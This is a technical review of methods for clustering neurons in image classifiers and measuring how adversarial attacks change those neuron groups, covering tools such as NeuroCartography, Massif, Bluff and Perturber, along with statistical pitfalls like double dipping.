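The Louvain algorithm starts with each neuron alone, moves neurons between communities as long as this raises $Q$, then treats each community as a single node and repeats. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) chose it as a baseline because it is fast and finds the number of communities by itself. But it produced communities that spanned too few layers when applied to a network's weights. A graph of activation similarities within one layer avoids this problem, though lowering the threshold for drawing an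 edge adds edges and can merge communities.

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) used the similarities themselves as edge weights, so it needed no threshold. Its formulation also allows soft membership, so a neuron could belong 70% to one group and 30% to another. Hard membership, which puts each neuron in only one group, is simpler, and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) used it for practicality. That paper counted two neurons as similar if the similarity of their concepts was at least 0.8. Hard membership forces a neuron that responds to two unrelated things into one group. Cao and colleagues avoid this by first dividing what each neuron responds to into separate sets of visual features and then grouping the sets, so a neuron can appear in several groups.

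Lange and colleagues also found a limit that applies to every method based on activation profiles. They grouped neurons in small, fully connected networks using "upstream" measures, which compare how neurons respond to inputs, and "downstream" measures, which compare how neurons affect the output or the loss. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. Activation profiles are upstream measures, so two neurons that an attack changes in the same way may have quite different effects on the prediction.

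### NeuroCartography: groups that share a concept

Park, Das and colleagues (2021) built NeuroCartography, a system that groups neurons in the same layer if they detect the same concept, such as a dog's face. They applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The system looks for neurons whose strongest responses are to the same images, then checks whether they respond to the same places in those images, rather than comparing full activation profiles.

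The first stage finds the 200 images that activate each neuron most strongly, out of about 1.2 million. The similarity of two neurons is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on either list (the Jaccard similarity). Comparing every pair of neurons would be slow, so the system uses hashing, which sorts neurons into buckets in such a way that similar ones are likely to land together. With the settings Park and colleagues chose, two neurons with similarity $s$ share a bucket with probability

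$$1 - (1 - s^3)^{2000}.$$

If two neurons share 36 of their 200 images, $s$ is about 0.1 and the probability is about 0.86. If they share 10, the probability is only about 0.03. Even 10 is far more than expected by chance, since two random lists of this length would share 0.03 images on average.

Neurons for cars and neurons for roads can pass the first stage together because cars and roads often appear in the same images. The second stage separates them by comparing their activation maps on up to 100 of the images. It marks the positions where each neuron's activation is above zero and measures how much the two sets overlap. Neurons that detect curves of different orientations passed the first stage together but ended up in different groups. The second stage also uses hashing, and two neurons join the same group if they share a bucket for even one image, which is a fairly permissive rule.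 The system can't put a neuron in more than one group, which is a problem for one InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Park and colleagues tested NeuroCartography's groups on 244 online workers. Each task showed image patches for six neurons, and the workers picked out any that belonged together. In most tasks, five neurons came from one group and the sixth was an intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for NeuroCartography's groups and 6.1% for groups picked by hand. When all six neurons were random, the error rate was 30.6%, which shows how easily people see a pattern where there is none. The groups are much easier to recognise than random sets, but this doesn't show that the network uses them as units.

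### Maps without borders

Krug and colleagues draw maps in which neurons with similar activation profiles lie near each other, and colours show how active each neuron is for one class. They compared eleven ways of placing the neurons on these maps.

One grouping method builds a graph by drawing an edge between the most similar 7.5% of neuron pairs, a threshold that Krug and colleagues chose by trial. In a layer of 128 neurons, this is about 610 of the 8,128 pairs. The method connects any separate pieces to the largest one, and then a layout algorithm pulls linked neurons together and pushes the others apart. A fixed percentage gives the same number of edges whether the top pairs have a correlation of 0.9 or 0.2, so the presence of edges isn't evidence of real groups.

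The other basic layouts were a self-organising map (a grid trained so that neighbouring cells are alike), three methods that compress the profiles to two dimensions (PCA, t-SNE and UMAP), and particle swarm optimisation, which treats each neuron as a particle. One force pulls particles with similar profiles together and pushes dissimilar ones apart, and a second spreads the particles evenly over the map. Balancing the two forces took careful tuning, so for the remaining five methods Krug and colleagues started from each of the other five layouts and applied only the spreading force.

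Most of the basic layouts were ruled out by eye. The self-organising map placed neurons that were active together in several separate regions. t-SNE left gaps, which the software fills by blending the nearest colours, so a few highly active neurons could look like the majority. The layouts that ended with particle swarm optimisation had fewer gaps and a rounder shape.

Krug and colleagues ran each of these remaining methods 100 times on the same profiles, for two small networks trained on handwritten digits. They counted a map as good if blurring changed it little and if its coloured areas were few and large. In the fully connected network, the two best methods were UMAP and t-SNE, each followed by particle swarm optimisation (PSO). Blurring changed the t-SNE version slightly less, but the difference wasn't significant, and the UMAP version had clearly better areas. In the convolutional network,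 UMAP with PSO ranked first on every measure, while t-SNE with PSO often did worse than simpler methods. They therefore preferred UMAP with PSO.

These measures give higher scores to smoother pictures, but they don't test whether a neuron's neighbours on the map are the neurons with the most similar profiles. The map also has no borders between groups, and the spreading step closes the gaps that might have suggested where one group ends. Clustering the profiles is therefore a better way to find groups than outlining areas on the map.

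Krug and colleagues did not test the maps on adversarial attacks. In their closest example, they changed 90% of the "T-shirt" labels in a test set of clothing images to "trouser". The map for the "trouser" images that the network seemed to misclassify looked like the map for correctly classified T-shirts. An attack that makes one class resemble another might show up in the same way, but this would need to be tested.

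### Do the groups survive a second sample?

K-means will divide even pure noise into $k$ groups, so its output alone is not evidence that the groups are real. A basic check is to repeat the procedure on different data. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* proposed running the algorithm on random subsets of the items and keeping the results that recur. For activation profiles, it makes more sense to split the images. The researcher builds a set of profiles from each half, groups the neurons separately with each set, and compares the results. Both groupings then contain the same neurons, and any disagreement comes from the choice of images or from the algorithm's random start.

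The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It looks at pairs of neurons. Let $T$ be the number of pairs in total, $A$ the number that the first grouping puts together, $B$ the number that the second puts together, and $S$ the number that both put together. If the group sizes stayed the same but the neurons were shuffled, the expected value of $S$ would be $E = AB/T$. The index is

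$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}.$$

It is 1 for identical groupings, averages 0 for random ones, and can be negative. Take six neurons, and suppose one half of the images gives {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and the other gives {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6}:

- There are $T = 15$ pairs.
- The first grouping puts $3 + 3 = 6$ pairs together, and the second puts $1 + 6 = 7$ together.
- Both put together the pair 1 and 2 and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6, so $S = 4$.
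- Chance would give $E = 6 \times 7 / 15 = 2.8$.

The adjusted index is therefore $(4 - 2.8)/(6.5 - 2.8) = 0.32$. The unadjusted Rand index, the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, is 10/15, or 0.67. Only neuron 3 changed groups, so a single neuron can greatly lower the adjusted index in a small layer.

A large group of inactive neurons can instead inflate the index. Suppose 300 of a layer's 512 neurons never respond, and both groupings put them together. Even if the other 212 are split at random into ten roughly equal groups each time, the index will be about 0.94. It is better to exclude inactive neurons before computing the index.

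### How many groups, and compared with what?

Repeating the check for different numbers of groups can help choose $k$. If the profiles form four clear groups and the researcher asks for five, the algorithm has to split one of them, and which one it splits may change from sample to sample. But von Luxburg shows that a stable grouping can still have the wrong number of groups. If there are three groups and two of them lie close together, k-means with $k = 2$ will reliably merge those two. She advises discarding completely unstable groupings, which is a weaker rule than trusting the most stable one.

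Raw instability scores also tend to rise with $k$, even in data with no groups. One solution is to divide the score by the score for a null model, which is shuffled data with no group structure. For activation profiles, a researcher can shuffle each neuron's responses across the images separately. Each neuron keeps its average and its proportion of zeros, but neurons that responded to the same images no longer do. A stricter version shuffles only within each class, so two neurons that both prefer cats still do, and any extra similarity in the real data must come from individual images. This doesn't work for profiles made of class averages, because shuffling within a class leaves them unchanged.

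Studies that group neurons by their weights have used similar comparisons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout (switching off random neurons during training) or pruning (removing weights) often divided into groups more cleanly than all 50 copies. If shuffling made no difference, this would happen for a given network only about 2% of the time. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared its groups with randomly chosen sets of neurons and found evidence that the real groups were more specialised.

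A search over $k$ also has to allow for there being no groups. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) used hierarchical clustering and tried every number of groups from 2 to one less than the number of neurons in the layer. This range excludes the cases where all the neurons form one group or each neuron is separate, so the method runs an extra test when the best number is at either end of the range, or when the groups are hardly tighter than a random baseline.

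### Fixed groups or new ones under attack?

Researchers studying attacks can group neurons by their responses to clean images and keep those groups, or form new groups from the attacked images. Fixed groups are simple to compare because each contains the same neurons before and after the attack. Similarly, when Krug and colleagues mapped a network during training, they computed the layout once, from the fully trained network, and used it for all 1,875 saved stages, so that only the colours changed.

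The average activation of a fixed group can hide that the group has broken up. If the average falls from 8 to 5, all the neurons may have fallen to 5, or half may have fallen to 2 while the rest stayed at 8. Reporting the spread within each group, or the correlations between its members, would reveal this. Neurons that respond only to attacked images need a separate list.

Regrouping the neurons on attacked images shows which ones the attack has brought together or separated, but it can miss a large change in activation. Grouping by correlation, for example, would miss an attack that halved every response. The group labels are also arbitrary, so group 3 on clean images need not correspond to group 3 on attacked ones. The researcher has to match the two sets of groups, for example by choosing the pairing in which the fewest neurons change groups.

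Groups can also change for reasons unrelated to the attack. To check this, a researcher can split the images into halves and form three groupings: one from the first half clean, one from the second half clean, and one from the second half attacked. If the two clean groupings have an index of 0.8 with each other, but the first clean grouping has an index of only 0.5 with the attacked one, the attack has probably changed the groups. If the two clean groupings also have an index of only 0.5, the result for the attacked grouping is not evidence that the attack had an effect. The researcher can also form a grouping from the second half with random noise of the same size as the attack, to separate the attack's effect from that of any small disturbance.

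Fixed groups are the better default for measuring how much a group changes, if they pass the split-half check. Forming new groups is then useful for testing whether the old ones still describe the network under attack.

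## How is a group's change under attack measured?

An attack can increase the activation of some neurons in a group and decrease that of others, and it can change one neuron's activation by 6 and another's by 0.6. Any single measure of the group's change therefore depends on whether increases and decreases can cancel out and on how much weight the most active neurons get.

### Three measures for one neuron

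As before, $R_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on clean image $i$. Let $R'_{ij}$ be its activation on the attacked version of that image. Over $N$ images, the neuron's signed change is the average difference:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(R'_{ij} - R_{ij}\big).$$

The absolute change drops the signs before averaging:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|R'_{ij} - R_{ij}\big|.$$

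The scaled change divides the signed change by the neuron's clean range, the gap between its highest and lowest activations on all the clean images in the study:

$$z_j = \frac{s_j}{\max_i R_{ij} - \min_i R_{ij}}.$$

Take the invented neurons a to d again. On clean images, a and b respond only to cats, c responds only to dogs, and d responds to one image of each. Suppose an attack on the two cat images has these effects:

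| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean cats | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Attacked cats | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 and 0 |
| Signed change | −0.6 | −6 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Absolute change | 0.6 | 6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Clean range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Scaled change | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0 |

The signed and absolute changes have the same size here because no neuron's response rises on one cat and falls on the other. If the attack had swapped d's responses from (1, 0) to (0, 1), d's signed change would still be 0, but its absolute change would be 1.

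*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the absolute change and calls it neuron sensitivity. For a convolutional neuron, this is the average absolute difference between the clean and attacked maps at each position. If a response of 8 moves from one corner of a four-position map to another, two positions change by 8 and the sensitivity is 4, although the map's mean and maximum stay the same. A neuron whose activation rises by 4 at every position gets the same score, so sensitivity can't distinguish a response that moved from one that grew.

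*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* uses the signed change, averaged over images. Earlier work had compared peak activations, which a few unusual images can determine.

### What to divide by

Dividing by the clean range gives neurons a and b the same scaled change, −0.6, since each loses 60% of its range. But the range depends only on the images with the highest and lowest activations. If a single unusual image had given neuron a an activation of 100, its scaled change would be −0.006. Dividing by the standard deviation, or by the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles, is less sensitive to outliers. A neuron that is silent on every clean image needs separate treatment, because all three methods would divide by zero.

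Change can also be measured by checking whether an attack pushes activations outside their range on clean images. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) recorded the range of each channel's activations over 10,000 training images in networks that compress images. Attacked images pushed some channels clearly outside their ranges, especially channels that natural images activate only weakly. In a classifier, this test can miss a change that matters. Neuron c reaches 0.8 on the attacked cats, which is inside its range because it reaches 1 on clean dogs, but no clean cat activates it at all. Recording a separate range for each class would catch this change.

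Dividing every neuron's activation by the same number does not solve the problem of scale. *CIFS* (2021), a study of channels in standard and robust classifiers, divides each channel's mean activation on a class by the largest such mean in the layer. This is convenient for charts, but it would divide all the values for our four neurons by 10, and b's change would still be ten times a's.

Zhang and colleagues instead divide by the neuron's clean activation on the same image and call the result the sensitivity ratio. For neuron c, it would be 0.8 divided by 0, which is undefined. Their measurements on VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, suggest that the ratio can be unstable even when the denominator isn't exactly zero. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and raised the budget from 1 to 8 steps per colour value. In the twelfth convolutional layer, the average ratio measured before the ReLU rose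 steadily from 0.83 to 1.54. After the ReLU, it jumped from 5.43 to 20.60 between budgets of 1 and 2, then fluctuated between about 17 and 21. ReLU leaves many clean activations at or near zero, so a few tiny denominators probably account for much of the average.

None of these measures shows how much a neuron's change matters to the prediction. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) also defines a "sensitivity" for each neuron, but as the smallest change to the neuron's output that would make the network misclassify the image. The size of a neuron's change under a given attack doesn't determine its sensitivity in this sense, and even a sensitive neuron may not change at all.

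### From neurons to a group

The simplest measure for a group is the average of its neurons' changes. The table gives three versions for two possible groups:

| Group | Mean signed change | Mean scaled change | Mean absolute scaled change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | −3.3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| a, b and c | −1.9 | −0.13 | 0.67 |

The raw mean of −3.3 for a and b comes almost entirely from b. If a had not changed, the mean would still be −3. The scaled mean of −0.6 describes both neurons accurately.

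Adding c brings the scaled mean close to zero, at −0.13, because c rises while a and b fall. This mean hides how far the neurons moved, which was two-thirds of their ranges on average (a mean absolute change of 0.67). Clustering by $1 - |r|$ would produce this group, so a researcher who uses that distance should flip c's sign before averaging. The three scaled changes are then −0.6, −0.6 and −0.8, with a mean of −0.67. All three neurons have moved from their normal response to cats towards their normal response to dogs.

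Taking absolute values stops increases and decreases from cancelling, but it also stops random fluctuations from cancelling. Suppose each neuron's change is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean absolute change will be about 0.4, however many neurons the group has. The signed mean of 25 such neurons, if they vary independently, will typically be within about 0.1 of zero. A mean absolute change of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what noise alone would produce. Reporting both means is better than reporting either one alone.

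### Massif: groups that the attack defines

So far the groups have come from similar activation profiles. Another approach is to run the attack and sort neurons by what it does to them. Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Massif*, an earlier system by the team that built Bluff, sort the neurons of the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 into three groups:

- Suppressed neurons are highly active on clean images but not on attacked ones.
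- Emphasized neurons are highly active on attacked images but not noticeably active on clean ones.
- Shared neurons are highly active on both.

Massif builds one graph from the clean images and another from the attacked images, then merges them. The nodes are the highly active neurons, and the edges are the most influential connections from one layer to the next. When a user hovers over an emphasized neuron, Massif highlights the neurons in the previous layer that influence it most, which are either shared or also emphasized. Massif also repeats the attack at different strengths and ranks the neurons within each group by the weakest attack that changes them.

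In Das and colleagues' example, a targeted attack with the Fast Gradient Method, a close relative of FGSM, makes the classifier label pandas as armadillos. Three emphasized neurons in a late layer, mixed5a, respond to scales, baskets and bumpy textures, which all look a little like armadillo skin. The bumpy-texture neuron gets its strongest input from a shared neuron for black circles and from three emphasized neurons for spider legs, grainy textures and the face of a white, hairy dog. These connections form a plausible route from altered pixels to "armadillo". But the example covers only one pair of classes, and Das and colleagues had planned but not yet run the experiments in which users would delete neurons to see whether the attack still worked.

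Sorting neurons this way turns a continuous change into a yes-or-no label, so the labels depend on the cut-off for "highly active". Suppose the cut-off is 0.45 for the average activations of neurons a to d on the two cats. Neuron a drops from 1 to 0.4 and counts as suppressed, c rises from 0 to 0.8 and counts as emphasized, and d stays at 0.5 and counts as shared. Neuron b drops from 10 to 4, the same proportion as a, but counts as shared because 4 is still above the cut-off. If we first scaled each neuron by its clean range, b would count as suppressed too. A low cut-off can hide suppression altogether. *CIFS* counts a channel as active if its activation exceeds 1% of the layer's maximum, which here would be 0.1, so neither a nor b would count as suppressed.

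### Bluff: adding the target class

Emphasized neurons can be of two kinds. Some normally respond to the class that the attacker wants, while others have nothing to do with either class. Bluff, also from 2020, separates them by adding clean images of the target class to the comparison. It sorts neurons into four groups:

- neurons important only to the original class;
- neurons important only to the target class;
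- neurons important to both classes;
- neurons important only to successfully attacked images.

A neuron that responds to scales on clean armadillos and attacked pandas, but not on clean pandas, would count as emphasized in Massif and as part of the target class in Bluff.

Das and colleagues define a neuron's importance to a set of images as the median, over the set, of the largest value in its activation map. In each layer, their system, Bluff, keeps the ten most important neurons for clean images of each class and the five most important for attacked images at each of ten attack strengths. The attack is PGD, with strengths of up to 0.5 in Euclidean norm. To measure a connection's influence, Bluff slides the part of the filter that links two neurons over the first neuron's activation map, keeps the largest result for each image, and takes the median over the images.

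Each layer's list has a fixed number of places, so a neuron's label depends on the other neurons in its layer. Suppose three neurons have importances of 5, 4 and 3 on clean images, and the list has room for two. If an attack raises the third neuron's importance to 6 and doesn't change the others, the second neuron drops off the list even though its importance is still 4.

Bluff measures a neuron's excitation as the difference between its median activations on attacked and clean images. This can miss changes in the neuron's activation on individual images. If a neuron's activations are 0, 5 and 10 on three clean images and 10, 5 and 0 on their attacked versions, both medians are 5, so its excitation is zero. The median of the absolute differences for each image is 10.

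In one case study, PGD makes the classifier label diamondback snakes as vine snakes. Some of the active neurons respond to snake-like patterns and matter to both classes. Others respond to blue objects such as birds, which is odd because vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues suggest that the attack uses these "blue" neurons to indirectly activate the neurons that normally support "vine snake".

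They then compare a weak attack, with a budget of 0.1, and a strong one, with a budget of 0.5. With the display limited to the 30% most activated neurons in each layer, the weak attack involves more attack-only neurons in all three examples:

| Original and target class | Weak attack | Strong attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
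| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks work by activating many unrelated features, which they call "death by a thousand cuts". The pattern is consistent, but it could have another explanation. Bluff includes only successful attacks, and a weak attack presumably succeeds on fewer images, which may be unusual to begin with. A panda photograph that the classifier almost gets wrong may activate neurons for spider legs or car hoods before anyone attacks it. A median over fewer images is also less stable. Comparing each set of attacked images with their clean versions would separate the two explanations.

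### Perturber: one group in two networks

Groups can also help compare a standard network with a robust one. Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, present Perturber, a web tool in which users alter a 3D scene and watch how chosen neurons respond. The tool offers ready-made groups of up to about 70 neurons. Some come from an earlier project that sorted InceptionV1's neurons into families by the patterns they detect. Sietzen and colleagues added groups of neurons related to dogs, cats, race cars and fire trucks. No attack was used to choose these groups, so an attack may not change them.

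Comparing the same neuron in two networks makes sense only if it does roughly the same job in both. There is no reason to expect this if the networks were trained separately from random weights. Sietzen and colleagues therefore made their robust model by training the standard model for about 50,000 more steps on attacked images. They assume that each neuron keeps its role, which is a reasonable approximation, but the images that most activate one example neuron look noticeably different across versions of the network.

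Perturber computes an adversarial perturbation and lets the user vary its strength with a slider. One user attacked a picture of a fire truck to make the network classify it as a badger. As the user increased the strength, two cat-related neurons in a middle layer became more active in the standard model but hardly changed in the robust one.

This comparison supports only a limited conclusion. The robust model's probability for "fire engine" fell to 6%, compared with 0.1% for the standard model, so something in the robust network must have changed that isn't visible in these two neurons. Perturber's users also choose one model on which to compute an attack, and both models receive the same image. If the user computed this attack on the standard model, we would expect the robust model to respond less, whatever its training. A fair test would compute a separate attack for each model and measure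 the whole group of cat neurons.

Sietzen and colleagues followed up other observations from their users with measurements on a second architecture, ResNet50. On images with misleading backgrounds, the adversarially trained model classified 12.3% correctly, compared with 22.3% for the standard model and 11.1% for guessing. A network whose neuron activations change little under adversarial attack can therefore still be fragile in other ways.

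### When the selection guarantees the result

If a researcher picks the neurons whose activation fell under attack and reports that it fell on average, the result is true by definition. The size of the average fall can also be misleading. Suppose the changes in a layer of 512 neurons are pure noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The 10% of neurons that fall most will show an average change of about −1.75. On a new set of images with independent noise, the same neurons will show an average change of about zero.

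Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping, the use of the same data to select something and then to test it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates it with a simulated brain scan. The simulated region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D, with noise added. The researchers selected the points where A exceeded D, then used the same data to test whether A also exceeded B. Because the true difference between A and B was zero, a valid test at the 5% level would give a false positive in about 5 of 100 simulations, but this one gave 20. Some points were selected because noise had raised their response to A, and the same noise then made A appear to exceed B. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of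 this kind in 57 of them.

Selecting neurons by their clean activations alone can also produce a fall. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes researchers who divide biological neurons by their activity before a treatment, then find that the neurons that began high have fallen and those that began low have risen. This can happen in pure noise, because a neuron with an unusually high first measurement will probably have a less extreme second one, an effect called regression to the mean.

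For example, suppose the true average activations of a layer's neurons on cats have a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher estimates each average from so few cats that the error also has a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the neurons with the highest 10% of estimates will appear to average about 2.5 above the layer's mean. On new cats, the same neurons will average only about 1.2 above it, even without an attack.

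Most studies of attacks use clean and attacked versions of the same images, which removes much of this error because a network gives the same activations every time it processes the same image. But a related problem remains. Neurons chosen for their high clean activations are near the top of their range and have little room to rise, so almost any disturbance of the image will tend to lower them. ReLU neurons chosen because their clean activations are zero cannot fall, so a disturbance can only raise them.

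Massif's suppressed neurons fall in activation under attack and its emphasized neurons rise by definition, so neither change is a finding. In Bluff, only the attack-only group depends on attacked images. The other three groups are chosen using clean images, so an attack need not change their activations, although neurons chosen for high activations on clean images will still tend to fall. The groups' definitions don't determine what the neurons respond to or which layers they are in, so those facts are informative. The number of neurons in a group is also informative if we know how many would qualify under random noise.

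A correlation can also be circular. Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons in a late layer by their absolute change under a targeted attack, and again by their contribution to the wrong class's score, which is the attacked activation times the weight to that class. The rank correlation averaged 0.43 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They take this as a sign that the neurons an attack changes most also contribute most to the error. But both rankings are calculated from the attacked activation, so a neuron that is very active on attacked images will tend to rank high in both. Some of the correlation may therefore come from this shared term. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against this practice of correlating a later measurement with the change that led to it.

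### Held-out images and matched noise

To avoid double dipping, researchers can select neurons on one set of images and measure their change on another. For example, they might attack 5,000 images, list the suppressed neurons, and then measure those same neurons on a different 5,000 images and their attacked versions. The clean and attacked versions of an image should stay in the same set. If the neurons' activations fell by 60% of their range on the first set and by 45% on the second, the researchers should report 45%.

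To account for the limits at the top and bottom of a neuron's range, the researcher needs to disturb the same images with random noise of the same size as the attack. Held-out images can't account for these limits, because they are the same for every image. Suppose noise takes neuron a from 1 to 0.9, b from 10 to 9 and c from 0 to 0.1. The scaled mean for a and b is then −0.1 under noise and −0.6 under attack, so the attack lowers it by 0.5 more than noise does.

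Random noise used for comparison with an attack should match both the attack's maximum change to a pixel value and its typical change. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget $\varepsilon$. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ has the same maximum, but its typical change (root mean square) is only about $0.58\varepsilon$. Choosing $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random for each value matches both. PGD changes pixel values by different amounts, and the simplest match is to shuffle the actual perturbation's values among the pixels, which preserves every size and destroys the pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared PGD with Gaussian noise at five standard severity levels that did not correspond to PGD's budgets, so some of the difference they found between attack and noise could come from size alone.

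The changes under attack and noise must also be compared directly. Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that, in experiments generally, a statistically significant effect in one condition and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the two effects differ. A significant fall under attack and a non-significant one under noise therefore do not show that the attack lowered the group more. The researcher should subtract the noise change from the attack change for each image and test whether the average difference is zero. Each image should count as one observation, with the group's average as its value. Fifty neurons with similar profiles tend to rise and fall together, so counting them as fifty independent observations would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

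Comparing the group with other neurons helps show whether the change is specific to the group. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* measured neurons that were not important to any class and found that successful attacks changed them only slightly. Such neurons may be less active to begin with, so their activations have less room to fall. A stricter comparison would use randomly chosen neurons from the same layer with clean activations similar to the group's.

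## Do attacked neurons turn to the same image regions?

Measures that reduce each channel's map to one number cannot detect a response that moves to another part of the image without changing in strength. Li and colleagues look for such moves by marking the image region where each neuron responds, before and after the attack, and clustering neurons with similar regions.

### From feature map to region mask

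Li and colleagues find a neuron's region in four steps:

1. Resize the image to a chosen size, for example from 224 by 224 pixels to 120 by 120.
2. Enlarge the neuron's 14-by-14 activation map to the same size.
3. Turn the enlarged map into ones and zeros by applying a threshold.
4. Multiply the image by the ones and zeros, which blacks out everything except the places where the neuron responds strongly.

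The ones and zeros form a region mask. Users can adjust the threshold, and their choice can determine whether the mask changes after an attack. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6.5 on a cat's face and 5.5 on its feet, and an attack swaps the two values. With a threshold of 6, the mask moves from the face to the feet. With a threshold of 5, the mask covers both regions before and after the attack, so it doesn't show the swap.

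A mask shows where a neuron's activation map is high, but not necessarily which pixels made it high, because each position in a deep layer's map depends on a wide area of the image. A discrepancy map tests the pixels directly. In the version that *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* describes, the researchers cover part of the image with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels, record how much the neuron's activation changes, then move the patch three pixels and repeat. This takes one pass through the network for each patch position. Li and colleagues chose masks because a single pass gives the masks of all the neurons.

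They study only the last convolutional layer because its neurons respond to recognisable things such as cat heads and car wheels, while earlier neurons respond to lines and colours. They also chose it because only a pooling step and a weighted sum separate the layer from the class scores.

### Which neurons are vulnerable?

Li and colleagues rank the 512 neurons in two ways. One starts from the image. They replace a small square of the clean image $x$ with the same square from the attacked image and run the network on the result, $x^{(p)}$, where $p$ is the pixel at the square's centre. Let $f_y$ be the probability of the true class and $f_t$ that of the wrong class the attack produced. The two effects of the square are

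$$b(p) = f_y(x) - f_y(x^{(p)}), \qquad a(p) = f_t(x^{(p)}) - f_t(x).$$

Repeating this across the image gives two vulnerability maps, one for the loss of the true class and one for the gain of the wrong class. By default, the system displays the top 20% of pixels in each. If $V$ is the set of pixels kept from one map and $M_j$ is the region in neuron $j$'s mask, the neuron's score is the Jaccard similarity of the two regions, also called intersection over union (IoU):

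$$\text{IoU}(M_j, V) = \frac{|M_j \cap V|}{|M_j \cup V|}.$$

A high score means the neuron responds in a part of the image where the perturbation does damage, but it doesn't show that the damage passes through that neuron. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the maps can miss squares that have an effect only in combination, because each square is tested alone.

The other ranking starts from the neurons. For each neuron, Li and colleagues multiply the activation by the weight to a class score, and compute a confidence interval for this product over the images of that class. Let the interval run from $L^y_j$ to $U^y_j$ for the true class and from $L^t_j$ to $U^t_j$ for the wrong one. The band gap is

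$$BG_j = \begin{cases} U^t_j - L^y_j & \text{if } L^y_j > U^t_j, \\ L^t_j - U^y_j & \text{if } L^t_j > U^y_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a neuron's interval is 3 to 4 for planes and 0 to 1 for cars, its band gap for an attack that turns planes into cars is −2. Li and colleagues also plot the products for the selected image and its attacked version, but found that ranking by the intervals was more stable than ranking by a single pair of images.

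As described, the intervals belong to the two classes, and the formula doesn't use the attacked image. The order of the neurons reverses when the user switches from planes attacked into cars to cars attacked into planes, as it should if the band gap measures how differently a neuron activates for the two classes. The band gap doesn't show whether the attack changed that neuron, so the user has to judge that from the plotted products and the masks.

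### Which masks does the clustering compare?

Li and colleagues cluster the neurons hierarchically. In their method section, they define the dissimilarity of two neurons as the Euclidean distance between the neurons' masked regions on the selected image. They don't state there whether the regions come from the clean image, the attacked one or both.

One sentence in the case study instead describes the distance as lying between each neuron's own clean and attacked regions. Taken literally, this gives one number per neuron, measuring how far its region moved. Neurons whose regions moved equally far in opposite directions would get the same number, so neurons in the same cluster would not necessarily share a region. But in the clusters found for the plane image, neurons do share regions, so the definition in the method section is more credible.

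The missing detail matters for the main result. If Li and colleagues clustered the cat image's neurons by their attacked masks, the clustering itself would guarantee that the members of a cluster respond to the same part of the attacked image. That agreement would be a finding if they clustered by the clean masks instead.

Euclidean distance also tends to be lower for small masks, even when they don't overlap. Two masks of 10 pixels each with no overlap differ at 20 pixels, so their distance is about 4.5. Two masks of 5,000 pixels each that share 4,500 differ at 1,000 pixels, so their distance is about 31.6. Yet the second pair is more alike, with an IoU of 0.82 compared with 0. Li and colleagues compared the two measures and saw no obvious advantage in either, but IoU is safer when mask sizes vary widely between neurons.

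### The cat: from face to feet

The first case is a cat image that the attacked classifier labels "dog". Li and colleagues chose it because it had the smallest perturbation among the cat images that attacks changed to "dog". The vulnerability map for the loss of "cat" covered much of the face and an area around the feet. From the 25 neurons whose masks overlapped this map most, they picked neuron 403. Its mask moved from the face to the feet, but the product of its activation and weight was similar for the clean and attacked images, so the ranking by neurons would have missed it.

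They then looked at neurons near 403 in the cluster tree. To summarise a cluster, the system shows the intersection of its masks (the pixels that every mask covers) or their union (the pixels that at least one mask covers):

| Cluster | Clean, intersection | Clean, union | Attacked, intersection | Attacked, union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 neurons | face | face and a foot | feet | feet |
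| 36 neurons | nothing | almost the whole image | feet | much of the lower body, but not the face |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack makes many neurons err alike, by overlooking the cat's face and responding to its feet.

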